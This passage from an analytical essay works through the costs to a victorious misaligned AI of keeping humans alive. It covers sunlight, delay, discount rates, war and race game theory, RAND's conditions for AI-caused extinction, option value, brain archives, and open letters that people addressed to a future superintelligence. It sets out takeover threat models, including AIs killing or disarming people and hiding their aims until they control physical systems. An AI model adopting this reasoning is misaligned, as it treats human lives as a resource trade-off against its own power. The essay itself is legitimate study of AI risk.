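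Unlike an AI that spread beyond the solar system, one that stayed would lose more by leaving Earth its sunlight than by a month's delay. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion of its remaining output. Earth's share of the sunlight is 27 times larger. Both losses together would be only about half a billionth of the Sun's remaining output.

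### Greenblatt's ranking

Greenblatt roughly estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth, or possibly less. He gives no figure for shelters, the third option he ranks, which falls between the other two.

At Ord's rate, a share of one billionth corresponds to five years of delay, so Greenblatt's limit for a preserved Earth is well above his guess of a one-month delay. Even if the delay were ten times as long as he guesses, the share lost would stay under a billionth.

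The trillionth for uploads corresponds to only about two days, and even a superintelligence might need longer than that to build enough scanners for eight billion brains. It could put everyone in shelters while it built the scanners, but it would have to spend resources on the shelters first. Or it could chemically preserve everyone's brains and scan them later, which would be quick but would kill people who might never wake up. Uploads would need very few resources to run, but an AI in a hurry might find that another option needs fewer at the start.

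### A gap in the swarm

Some of these estimates may be too low. The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sunlight assumes that the swarm lets through exactly the light that would have hit Earth. That is hard to arrange because collectors orbiting closer to the Sun would move faster than Earth, so a gap between them would not stay in line with it.

The AI could leave a permanent gap all the way round, following Earth's path. Just inside Earth's orbit this gap would be a ring as wide as Earth, with a length of 2π*d* and a width of 2*R*. Its share of the whole sphere is

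(2π*d* × 2*R*) / 4π*d*² = *R* / *d* ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵.

This is nearly 100,000 times the share of sunlight that Earth receives. On Arnault's fortune it would be $7 million instead of $77.

A swarm closer to the Sun would need an even wider gap, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth and light from its whole face converges on us. For people on Earth to keep seeing the full Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the ring-shaped gap would have to take up about 0.7 percent of the sphere.

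| How the AI lights Earth | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lets through only the light that would hit Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Closes the swarm and lights Earth with lamps, losing two-thirds of the power | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | $230 |
| Opening at Mercury's distance that follows Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Fixed ring just inside Earth's orbit | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7 million |
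| Fixed ring at Mercury's distance | 0.7 percent | $1.3 billion |

The AI could choose a design that gives up less power. It could turn each collector edge-on whenever that collector passed between Earth and the Sun, in effect creating an opening that follows Earth. Or it could leave no gap and send some of the collected power back to Earth as artificial daylight. That would take about three times Yudkowsky's figure, still far less than any of the gaps, but people would never see the real Sun again.

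Suppose an AI bound for other galaxies spent a year collecting energy to launch its probes. Even the most wasteful design, which would take 0.7 percent of that energy, would delay it by less than three days. But an AI that planned to stay would lose 0.7 percent of its energy permanently, which is about seven million times Greenblatt's billionth. It would also have to leave Earth's metals in the ground. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so an AI that wanted to use all the matter in the solar system would give up about that share of it. This is far less than 0.7 percent, but nearly 7,000 times the share of sunlight that reaches Earth.

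### Waste heat and upkeep

The swarm would also heat Earth. Computers and factories around the Sun would turn almost all the power they used into heat and radiate it away as infrared. If the swarm used the Sun's entire output and radiated equally in all directions, Earth would receive as much power as it does now, but as infrared instead of sunlight. Earth might then be dark but only about ten degrees cooler than today, although Soares expects it to freeze. If the AI also opened a gap to let sunlight through, Earth's average temperature would be above 45°C, compared with about 15°C now, and most people could not live there. To prevent this, the AI would have to point its radiators away from Earth or put a heat shield nearby. A shield a few times as wide as Earth would be tiny compared with the swarm, but the AI would have to plan for it.

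The AI would also have to maintain the shield and any openings, lamps and habitats for as long as it kept humans. This upkeep would take the same share of the Sun's output however long it lasted, and a smaller share of the AI's total energy once it owned other stars. Humans might complicate the AI's plans in other ways, and it might want to guard them, but most of this work would be near Earth and need not affect factories in another galaxy.

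Humans would need more resources if their population grew. At 1 percent growth a year, eight billion people would become about 170 trillion in a thousand years. They would need almost 100 times as much sunlight as Earth receives, even with the efficient farming described earlier. That is still less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output, but growth at that rate could not continue for many thousands of years. The AI would have to limit the number of people or the share of resources they could use.

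### An impatient AI

The low estimates for delay count only the galaxies the AI would lose by waiting, so they hold only if it doesn't mind getting the rest later. Most people do mind waiting, and an AI might too.

A discount rate measures this impatience. An agent with a yearly discount rate *r* multiplies the value of anything *t* years away by e^(−*rt*). If the AI has to put off all the things it wants by a month, it loses a fraction 1 − e^(−*r*/12) of their value, or about *r*/12 when *r* is small.

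| Discount rate per year | When a future benefit counts half | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000012 percent | in 58 million years | 1 billionth |
| 0.0012 percent | in 58,000 years | 1 millionth |
| 5 percent | in 14 years | 0.4 percent |
| 50 percent | in 17 months | 4 percent |

Greenblatt accepts that very slight care might not save people if a month's delay would lose the AI much more than a millionth of what it values. As the table shows, an AI would lose a millionth from that delay even if it gave half weight to events 58,000 years away, which would be extremely far-sighted by human standards.

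Suppose an AI discounts the future at 5 percent a year, which would not be unusual for a human investor, and values everything it could do after the takeover at 100. If it waits a month to keep Earth livable, that value falls to 99.58. If it will give up only a billionth of the value for humans, it can wait 0.6 seconds. If it will give up a thousandth, it can wait about a week, which might be long enough to put some people in shelters but probably not to protect the whole planet. To wait the full month, it would have to care about humans more than four million times as much as an AI willing to give up only a billionth.

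A patient AI could also have reason to hurry. If it thought it had a 5 percent chance of losing power each year until it expanded into space, each month of waiting would reduce its expected gain by about 0.4 percent. If it were racing rival AIs, it could lose a lot by waiting even a few days.

Greenblatt replies that impatience makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would value a takeover less if it took years, and it may prefer a deal with humans that benefits it sooner. This is a good answer for very impatient AIs. With a discount rate of 50 percent, an AI would value a takeover that took ten years at less than 1 percent of an immediate one. But with a rate of 5 percent, it would value it at about 61 percent. Such an AI could think a takeover well worth a ten-year wait and still refuse, once it had won, to wait another month to keep Earth livable.

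## Would living humans be too dangerous to keep?

An AI would have to give up the sunlight and accept the month's delay even to keep people who did it no harm. But people who had just lost control of their planet might sabotage the AI's power stations, help a competing AI or build a new one. Even a small danger could matter more than the sunlight. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is as bad, on average, as losing a millionth of everything, and Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would probably take at most a billionth, which is a thousand times less.

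### A second superintelligence

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Humans alone might not threaten a dominant AI, but a second superintelligence could. The AI could protect itself by making everything it owns strong enough to withstand whatever people built, or by watching them closely enough to catch every attempt. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than either, especially since they would be trying to evade the surveillance.

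Soares offers the danger from living humans as an extra reason for an AI to kill them. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, names an AI using up Earth for resources as the most likely cause of extinction.

A commenter under Soares's post replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. The guards would use few resources compared with keeping the person's body alive, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. They could also run the humans' habitat and its machinery. The AI would not need to invent anything, because it would be using the same kinds of software and robots everywhere else.

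Whether an AI could guard everyone would depend on how much energy it had. Suppose, for illustration, that each of eight billion people had ten guards, and each guard drew one kilowatt, roughly what one of today's most powerful AI chips uses. The guards would need 80 terawatts. That is a tenth of the sunlight needed to feed the same people by efficient farming, and about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Even if each guard needed a thousand chips, the total would be less than the sunlight that falls on Earth. But 80 terawatts is also about four times as much power as humanity uses today, so an AI that had only just seized the world's power stations could not run that many guards.

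An AI might be able to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence without killing them. Building one takes chip factories, large data centres and a great deal of electricity, all of which are easier to find than a conspiracy. An AI that took these away and stopped people from replacing them would have little to fear from people living in villages. Soares considered a future in which humans survive but are "shackled forever to a low tech level", though he thought it unlikely.

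In the same discussion, Christiano claimed more broadly that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He gave no calculation. If he is right, the AI's average loss would be less than a billionth of its resources even if "inconvenience" meant losing everything, which is no more than Greenblatt's upper limit for preserving Earth.

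Soares could accept all this and still be right that killing people is easier than guarding them. A wholly indifferent AI will choose whichever option takes fewer resources, however small the difference. But an AI that has some reason to keep humans will weigh that reason against the resources needed to guard them, and if those are as small as Christiano estimates, a very weak reason would be enough.

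### Before the AI is secure

Christiano's price is for an AI that has already won. He agrees that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weaker AI to win. The danger from humans changes over time, and it helps to distinguish three periods:

- **The struggle for control.** Governments still have armies, and people can still switch off data centres.
- **The insecure time afterwards.** The AI holds most of the power but could lose it to a revolt or a new AI.
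- **Settled dominance.** Nothing that humans could do would threaten the AI.

People would be most dangerous to an AI during the takeover itself, when it has the fewest guards. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people because they would be less confident of winning otherwise. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. After a successful takeover, while its control was still insecure, an AI might kill most of the survivors because they could still pose a slight threat.

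Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs only about as capable as humans could take over by quickly coming to rival humanity in numbers and resources. Such AIs would have much more to fear from humans than a superintelligence would.

An AI and humanity might both do better by making a deal than by fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of why countries fight even though war destroys things both sides want. Suppose an AI and humanity are disputing resources worth 100. The AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and taking them all, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, war is worth 50 to the AI and 30 to the humans, so any peaceful split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both.

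But AIs may grow more powerful quickly. If the AI would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war next year, war would then be worth 80 to it, so it would accept no deal that gave it less. That would leave the humans with 20 at most, so they would do better to fight now, which would get them 30 on average. The AI could promise to stick to today's split, but nobody could make it keep the promise. If the AI can see that the humans have a reason to attack, it also has a reason to attack first.

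Soares worries that humans could build a second superintelligence. This is a similar problem with the sides reversed, because humans could promise the AI never to build one, but it would have no way to hold their grandchildren to that promise.

Goldstein adds that each side might misjudge its chances of winning, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. It would also be hard to negotiate limits on the fighting. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have neither, in which case it would get nothing in return for sparing ours.

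He limits all this to AIs with roughly human levels of power. When one side is vastly stronger, he says, the theory applies no more than it does to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by going to war. An AI that powerful would no longer need to kill people for its own safety, but the risk of losses would not deter it from killing them either, so their survival would depend on what it wanted.

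### Would killing people help?

Even a weak AI might do better by killing few people. Greenblatt observes that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. An AI might also want to keep human allies for a while.

Several readers of the notes objected that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule. Greenblatt answered that a country living off its minerals needs very few of its citizens. Another reader replied that the leaders of such a country still have to sell the minerals abroad, and a massacre might bring sanctions. An AI that meant to take over the whole world, the reader argued, would not need customers. Greenblatt accepted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a human plotter.

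An AI that killed everyone before robots could run the power stations and chip factories would soon have no electricity. Greenblatt points to the scenario published by the AI 2027 project, in which the AIs gain power gradually. By the time they kill people, doing so makes almost no difference to their chances of taking over. Mass killing any earlier would have risked a fierce response, which the AIs could avoid by waiting.

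He also asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90 percent of people instead of 30 percent. Once it had defeated the armies and closed the AI laboratories, killing farmers in remote valleys would hardly improve its chances. The wish for power therefore explains killing many people better than it explains killing everyone.

### Destroying something it would later want

An AI might kill people during the struggle even if it would have preferred to keep them afterwards. Suppose it values defeat at 0, victory without humans at 100, and victory with humans alive at 101. It has a 90 percent chance of winning if it kills them and an 88 percent chance if it doesn't. Killing them is worth 90 on average, and sparing them is worth 0.88 × 101, or about 88.9. So it kills them, even though after winning it would give up 1 percent of what it had won to have them back.

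The AI in this example would spare people if doing so lowered its chance of winning by only half a percentage point. But an AI whose preference for sparing them was ten million times weaker, worth a billionth of its resources, would kill everyone for almost any improvement in its chances. This is why Greenblatt thinks extremely small amounts of motivation could save people from the AI's industrial growth, but probably not from the takeover itself.

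Armies have made similar choices. In February 1944 Allied bombers destroyed the ancient abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy because commanders feared that German soldiers were using it, though hardly anyone on either side wanted it gone. The monks rebuilt the abbey after the war, but an AI could not bring back people it had killed unless it had kept the means to restore them.

### Races between AIs

The AI's most dangerous opponents might be other AIs. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI fighting a competitor might seize land and power stations that people depend on, or expand too fast to keep Earth livable.

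His reasoning depends on the difference between what AIs gain together and what one gains at another's expense. Suppose two equally strong AIs, A and B, each double their industry every two days, and protecting humans would take a four-day pause. If both pause, they lose only about two trillionths of the galaxies they could have reached, at the rate Ord calculates. But if only A pauses, B doubles twice and ends up with four times as much industry as A. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their strength, B gets 80 percent and A gets 20 percent.

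Suppose too that each AI values human survival as much as 1 percent of the universe, and that humans survive only if both AIs pause. The results are then as follows, leaving out the two trillionths:

| | B pauses | B keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 51 each, humans survive | A gets 20, B gets 80 |
| **A keeps building** | A gets 80, B gets 20 | 50 each |

Whatever B does, A gets more by building. The same is true for B, so both build and all humans die, although both AIs would have preferred to pause together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A were certain that B would pause, A would pause only if it valued human survival at more than 30.

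The AIs could escape an industrial race by making an agreement and checking that both kept it. They might be able to inspect each other's factories, or even code. Greenblatt therefore treats such a race as a reason for mass death only if the AIs fail to coordinate and protecting humans would take a substantial share of any one AI's resources.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the race would end quickly, and the winner could then pause without being overtaken by a rival. Humans would be safer from this danger in the sort of sudden takeover that Soares and Yudkowsky fear.

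Competition could also make AIs attack sooner. One reader of Redwood Research's notes argued that a risky plan looks better to an AI if another AI might try to seize power at any moment. A different reader doubted that the number of AIs mattered much, since any AI that was not all-powerful would gain from removing humans. Greenblatt replied that even if a typical rogue AI would gain nothing from mass killing, at least one is more likely to gain from it if there are many. For example, if each of twenty AIs independently had a 5 percent chance of standing to gain, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did.

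### Would humans fight back?

In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argues that a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. He thinks it unlikely that billions would die as a by-product of industry while the rest lived on, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately. They would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them.

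Levin says billions would die by accident only if the AI disempowered everyone almost at once. It would also need an oddly balanced attitude to humans, caring enough to take power without killing them, even if that was harder, but not enough to mind when its factories killed billions.

Levin adds that societies can limit the damage from an attack until their defences fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. An army may protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but once the army is beaten, massacres can follow. Hospitals keep deaths down in an epidemic until they have too many patients. He expects the same pattern in a war against a hostile superintelligence. He also compares such a war to air accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the accidents that do kill people, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around half the passengers.

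The passengers in a plane are all in the same crash, though, whereas people are spread over every continent, and some would be much harder to reach than others. Large disasters have killed many people but not everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century.

Levin's argument about resistance also depends on people being able to resist when the oceans are in danger. If the AI had already taken their weapons and factories, as Greenblatt assumes, they could be desperate and still pose no threat to it. Even an AI that gained power over several years with human cooperation, as in the AI 2027 scenario, could disarm people before they saw any need to fight.

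But Levin gives a good reason to doubt that humans who still had armies would put up with an AI starting to ruin the planet. His prediction also allows for survivors, because he counts extinction and a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions as one outcome.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its choices as carefully as these examples assume. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or deliberately malicious character. An AI like that might kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests. It would struggle more with a takeover that needed years of patient planning, but if it succeeded, people would not be safe just because it could easily support them and had plenty of guards to watch them.

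### How hard would extinction be?

Many forecasters doubt that an AI could kill everyone even if it tried. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who called this perhaps the most common argument entrants made against extinction by AI.

The RAND team studied in 2025 whether AI could drive humans extinct. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, team member Michael Vermeer explains that the team first hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could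 eventually revive the species.

The team found that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. To succeed, an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that could bring it about;
- the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without humans, because it would have to pursue the survivors after society collapsed.

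Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

These requirements protect people well against an AI that is still hiding among them, but much less against a dominant AI, which already controls the physical systems and no longer needs to hide. If it can also run its industry without human workers, the only requirement left is the aim of killing people. The finding about accidents also doesn't cover an AI whose factories boil the oceans after a takeover. Such an AI could kill people without wanting them dead, by continuing to build after it knew what would happen.

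The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI in control would probably stay in control, so it would have billions of years to finish whatever it had planned. Even if scattered survivors outlasted a war, the AI could therefore still kill them later. But it would also have no urgent need to kill them, and could wait until it knew whether it wanted them alive.

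### Archives cannot rebel

An AI that was afraid of eight billion people might be able to live with 40,000. If each person had ten guards that used one kilowatt apiece, the guards would need 400 megawatts, less than many single power stations produce today. The AI could supply this power long before it had built anything in space. It could also put the people somewhere isolated and keep out anything that might help them make advanced chips. Fear of humans is therefore a much stronger reason to keep very few of them than to keep none.

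If even a small reserve seemed too risky, the AI could keep an archive of brain scans or frozen embryos, which cannot sabotage a power station or build a second superintelligence. The AI would have to protect the archive from decay and accidents, but would not have to watch it for signs of revolt. A running upload would be less safe than a stored scan because it could think and might look for a way out of its simulation, but the AI could pause it at any time and inspect what it had been doing.

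However, making a good archive takes time, and an AI would have the least time when it was most afraid of people. Scanning eight billion brains would require an enormous industry, and an AI with that much industry would have little to fear from the people it was scanning. During a war, it could save mainly what people had already stored, such as embryos in fertility clinics, genome databases and libraries. The manuscripts at Monte Cassino survived because two German officers had arranged to move the abbey's archives to Rome months before the bombing. An AI that spared the clinics and databases might likewise be able to bring back the human species, but it could not bring back the people it had killed.

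## What is keeping humans worth to an AI unsure of its own goals?

An AI might spare the fertility clinics and databases, or the people themselves, because it was unsure what it would later want. If it let everyone die and then found that its goals required living humans, it might be unable to get them back. Economists began working out the value of this kind of caution in the 1970s, while studying what to do about forests.

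### Forests and roads

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners could put off the road and still build it later, but they could not bring back an old forest once it was felled. Nobody knew how much people would one day value the forest, so the usual method was to compare its expected value with the value of the road. Henry proved that this method leads people to take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the same problem.

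Suppose a woman owns a forest and can clear it for farming now, clear it in ten years or leave it standing. If she clears it now, she earns 10 from crops in the first ten years and 50 afterwards. The standing forest earns nothing at first. In ten years biologists will know whether it contains a valuable medicine. There is a 40 percent chance that it does, in which case the standing forest would be worth 100. Otherwise the standing forest is worth nothing.

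The owner should wait before deciding whether to clear the forest, because she can then act on what the biologists find. She has a 40 percent chance of getting 100 from the medicine, and a 60 percent chance of clearing the forest late and getting 50. That comes to 70 on average, while clearing the land at once earns 60 in all. An owner who compared only the average values after ten years, 40 for the forest and 50 for the farm, would clear the land at once.

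Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general rule. Let B₁(0) and B₁(1) be the first-period benefits of leaving the forest and of clearing it. Let B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) be the second-period benefits, where θ stands for whatever nobody knows yet. E means the average over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Clearing the forest now is worth

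B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] = 10 + 50 = 60.

Waiting, learning and then choosing is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] = 0 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70.

An owner who waits but learns nothing can only pick the better average:

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} = 0 + max{40, 50} = 50.

Fisher calls the difference between the last two figures, here 20, the option value. It cannot be negative, because the owner can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* uses a stricter measure, which counts only the gain over the best plan the owner could commit to today. On that measure, the option is worth 10. Fisher concedes that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" had simply used the averages.

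Waiting has option value only if the owner might learn something in the meantime. If the biologists finish their work with probability *q*, waiting is worth 50 + 20*q*, and the owner should clear the forest at once unless *q* is above one half. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that delay can also reduce the benefits of acting or make acting impossible, and that reversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD chapter likewise notes that people can replant a felled forest, though it won't be the same forest, and that they may one day recreate extinct species.

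Economists have rarely measured option value in practice, and their results vary. The OECD cites Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified keeping more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. It also cites Corrigan and colleagues, who asked 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 percent of what people would pay for the clean-up.

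Some things have value that nobody predicted. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe a wild relative of corn found on remote Mexican land that was due for development. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year. They estimated that a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and ground preparation. Farmers still sow corn every year, so those savings have not yet come, but plant breeders could not have tried to produce the hybrid if development had destroyed the grass before botanists found it.

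### The same sum for an AI

A dominant AI that could let humans die is in a similar position to the forest's owner. Four numbers matter:

- *p*, the chance that humans prove valuable under the goals the AI eventually settles on;
- *q*, the chance that it finds this out;
- *V*, how valuable they would then be;
- *c*, what it gives up to keep them.

Both *V* and *c* are shares of everything the AI could ever own. It gains by keeping humans if

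*q* × *p* × *V* > *c*.

The real values are unknown, so this example uses invented ones: *q* = 0.5, *p* = 0.001, *V* = 10⁻⁵ and *c* = 10⁻¹⁰. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.001 × 10⁻⁵, or 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 50 times *c*. With these values, the AI keeps humans even though it is 99.9 percent sure that they will never be useful to it.

These shares are easier to picture as galaxies. Ord calculated that an AI leaving Earth now could reach at most about 20 billion of them. In the example, the AI gives up two galaxies for a one-in-2,000 chance of something worth 200,000 galaxies. At Ord's rate of loss, it would lose two galaxies by waiting about half a year. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would delay it by only a month. His rough upper limit for preserving Earth is a billionth of the reachable galaxies, or about 20. Even if the AI gave up that many, its expected gain would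 be five times as large.

The formula assumes that the AI gets nothing from humans unless it discovers what they are good for. If human survival were itself one of the AI's goals, the AI would benefit from keeping humans even if it never found this out, and the case for keeping them would be stronger.

An impatient AI would reach a different answer. If it discounted the future at 5 percent a year, it would lose about 0.4 percent of everything it valued by waiting a month. That loss is 800,000 times what the option is worth in this example, even before the AI discounts the value it would get from humans later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that an agent may also not become more cautious when it expects to learn if it strongly dislikes having less in one period in return for more in another. An AI that hated any interruption to its growth might be such an agent.

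### Why not keep only an archive?

Besides keeping humans or losing them, the AI could store brain scans, cells and records and let the living people die. Suppose such an archive takes almost no resources and would let the AI recover 99 percent of *V* if humans proved valuable. The 99 percent is generous, given how much an archive might miss.

The archive alone is worth 99 percent of 5 × 10⁻⁹, or 4.95 × 10⁻⁹. Living people add only the remaining 1 percent, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the AI would lose twice that, 10⁻¹⁰, by keeping them alive. It therefore keeps the archive and lets everyone die, although it would have spared them if there were no archive.

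If the archive recovers a fraction *r* of the value, the test for living humans becomes

(1 − *r*) × *q* × *p* × *V* > *c*.

The table shows how far each number would have to move for the AI to keep living people, if the others stayed the same.

| Number | Value in the example | Needed without an archive | Needed with a 99 percent archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance that humans prove valuable | 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 50,000 | above 1 in 500 |
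| *q*, chance that the AI finds out | 50 percent | above 1 percent | impossible: even certainty would only break even |
| *V*, their value if so | 1 hundred-thousandth | above 1 five-millionth | above 1 fifty-thousandth |
| *c*, cost of keeping them | 1 ten-billionth | below 1 two-hundred-millionth | below 1 twenty-billionth |

The result is also very sensitive to how good the archive is. The AI would keep living people if the archive allowed 97 percent recovery instead of 99, or if the AI thought there was even a 2 percent chance that the archive would fail completely. With a 5 percent chance of failure, living people would add about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, three times what the AI would give up to keep them. An AI that had never brought a person back from a scan would have trouble being 99 percent sure that it could.

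An archive would also hold only what the AI had thought to record. The mountainside preserved the wild corn before anyone had found it. A seed bank could have preserved the corn far more cheaply than a whole mountainside, but only after someone had found it.

Building the archive might also take a lot of resources. If it took more than 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of what the AI has, the AI would do better to keep living people and skip the archive. At Ord's rate, that share is equivalent to a delay of just over three months.

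A small reserve of humans might be worth keeping in addition to an archive, even if keeping eight billion people would not be. Feeding 40,000 people takes about 10⁻¹⁷ of the Sun's output. Even if shelters and guards multiplied the resources needed by a thousand, and the reserve preserved only a tenth of what the archive missed, it would still be worth 500 times the resources it used. Fisher and Krutilla's model similarly shows that when land can be divided and knowledge will grow, an owner should preserve more of it, though not necessarily all of it. A critic of the option-value argument remarked that conserving three-toed sloths takes a few thousand sloths, not a billion. Option value gives an AI a good reason to keep some humans but a much weaker reason to keep everyone.

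### Letters to a future superintelligence

Some writers have addressed this argument to the AI itself, hoping that future systems will read it, perhaps in their training data. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, writes mainly for what he calls a "Young AI", one that has started improving itself but is not yet superintelligent. He argues that killing humans would rule out every plan that needs them, and that an AI that spares them can still kill them later. He also puts the value of the atoms in human bodies at less than a ten-billionth of the AI's resources, so it would gain very little from killing people for their material.

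Turchin also tells the AI that its present goals may not be its real ones, and that if it kills its creators, who know the correct version, it will never find out what that is. This would matter to an AI that wanted to do what its creators meant and had misunderstood them, but much less to a misaligned AI, whose goals are whatever its training happened to produce. Its creators would not know those goals either. They could tell it how they had trained it, but it could also learn that from their records.

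In 2023 James Miller, an economist at Smith College, wrote an open letter to a future superintelligence with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. They develop Turchin's argument about option value. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers, they say, should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and it might learn of a reason to want humans. It could try to recreate them, but this might take more resources than keeping them, and people would trust it less afterwards. If the AI is determined to kill everyone anyway, they ask it to first make sure it can bring people back. They concede a lot with this request, because an AI with a good archive could grant it and still kill everyone alive.

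The letter also warns the AI that it may misunderstand its own utility function, the rule by which an agent ranks possible outcomes. The letter suggests two ways this could happen. Training can produce a system that pursues different goals from those its trainers intended, and the system may not notice. Or the AI might have hidden a goal from itself on purpose. For example, if it hated seeing a certain word, an enemy could threaten to display the word unless the AI obeyed. The AI could protect itself by deleting all record of the dislike, but it would then be wrong about what it wanted. The letter asks the AI not to kill humans until it is extremely confident that it understands itself.

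The first possibility is realistic, since neither engineers nor today's AI models can determine a model's goals from its internal numbers. The second gives humans less protection, because an AI that had hidden a wish to keep people alive would presumably also have left itself an instruction not to kill them.

Chakrabarti (2025), a doctoral student at Goldsmiths in London, revised the letter using readers' comments. He extended the passage on option value from humans to the whole biosphere. He dropped the section on the utility function, except for its warnings that the AI's designers may have hidden parts of its programming from it and that a sign may have flipped somewhere in its calculations, making it attack something it should protect. He also suggested that human thinking might complement the AI's own, which would be a reason to keep both kinds. The first letter asked the AI to spare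 humanity, but Chakrabarti says he seeks only a deferral, "perhaps for hundreds of human years".

Both changes affect whether keeping humans is worthwhile for the AI. An AI could not protect the whole biosphere by putting a few thousand people in a shelter, so Chakrabarti's version would require keeping something closer to a livable Earth, which takes more resources. Option value does support a deferral, since it gives the AI a reason to wait until it knows more, but it gives no reason to keep waiting after that. Both letters also appeal to simulations and aliens, but those reasons would have to come from someone else.

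### Humans as a backup

Humans might also be useful if the AI's own systems failed. A software flaw could spread to every copy of the AI, or a physical event could damage electronics everywhere at once. People would not share the software flaw, and they could survive without working computers because they live on food, heal themselves and have children. They might then restart the machines. An archive could not do this, because a person or a working machine would have to read it.

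Suppose such a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would lose the AI everything unless humans repaired the damage, which they always could. Keeping them would then be worth a millionth of the AI's resources, 10,000 times the share it would use to keep them in the earlier example. But the AI could build other backups first. It could leave sealed machines on the Moon, with different hardware and independently written software, to restart everything if it stopped responding. If these backups failed only one time in a million, keeping humans as well would be worth only a trillionth of the AI's resources, a hundredth of the share needed to keep them. A few thousand people might still need few enough resources to be worth keeping.

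The bigger difficulty is getting people to want to help. If the AI failed completely, humans would be free of it for the first time since the takeover and would have little reason to switch it back on. The AI might try to raise obedient, contented caretakers, but people who had never made a decision for themselves might cope badly with an emergency the AI had not foreseen. The caretakers would also need to know how to repair advanced computers, and an AI afraid of a second superintelligence would want to keep that knowledge from them.

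A few thousand people could not build a modern chip industry from scratch, so they would depend on spare parts and instructions that the AI had stored for them. Machines could use those too, so humans are a plausible backup only against a failure that disables every kind of machine the AI can think of but leaves people and the spare parts unharmed.

### When the AI makes up its mind

One reader answered the 2023 letter in the role of an AI that wants only to make as many squiggles as possible. This AI agrees that humans might be useful in some way it has not thought of, and says it will probably keep them in some form for now because doing so takes so few resources. But its top priority is working out its strategy. Once it is powerful enough to know the best plan, humans will survive only if they are necessary for that plan.

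This follows from the economists' model, in which the owner clears the forest as soon as she learns that it contains no medicine. In the worked example, the AI has a 50 percent chance of finding out whether humans are valuable. If it finds out, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that they are not, and the option then expires.

How long the AI had this reason to keep humans would depend on what it was unsure about. It could perhaps settle questions about its own goals by thinking, which might take a superintelligence days. Settling questions about distant parts of the universe would require going there, and even light takes tens of thousands of years to cross our galaxy. Turchin also expects an AI to keep discovering properties of the universe that could make it regret what it has destroyed. Doubts about the outside world could therefore protect humans for far longer than doubts about goals, but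 only if humans might matter to the answer.

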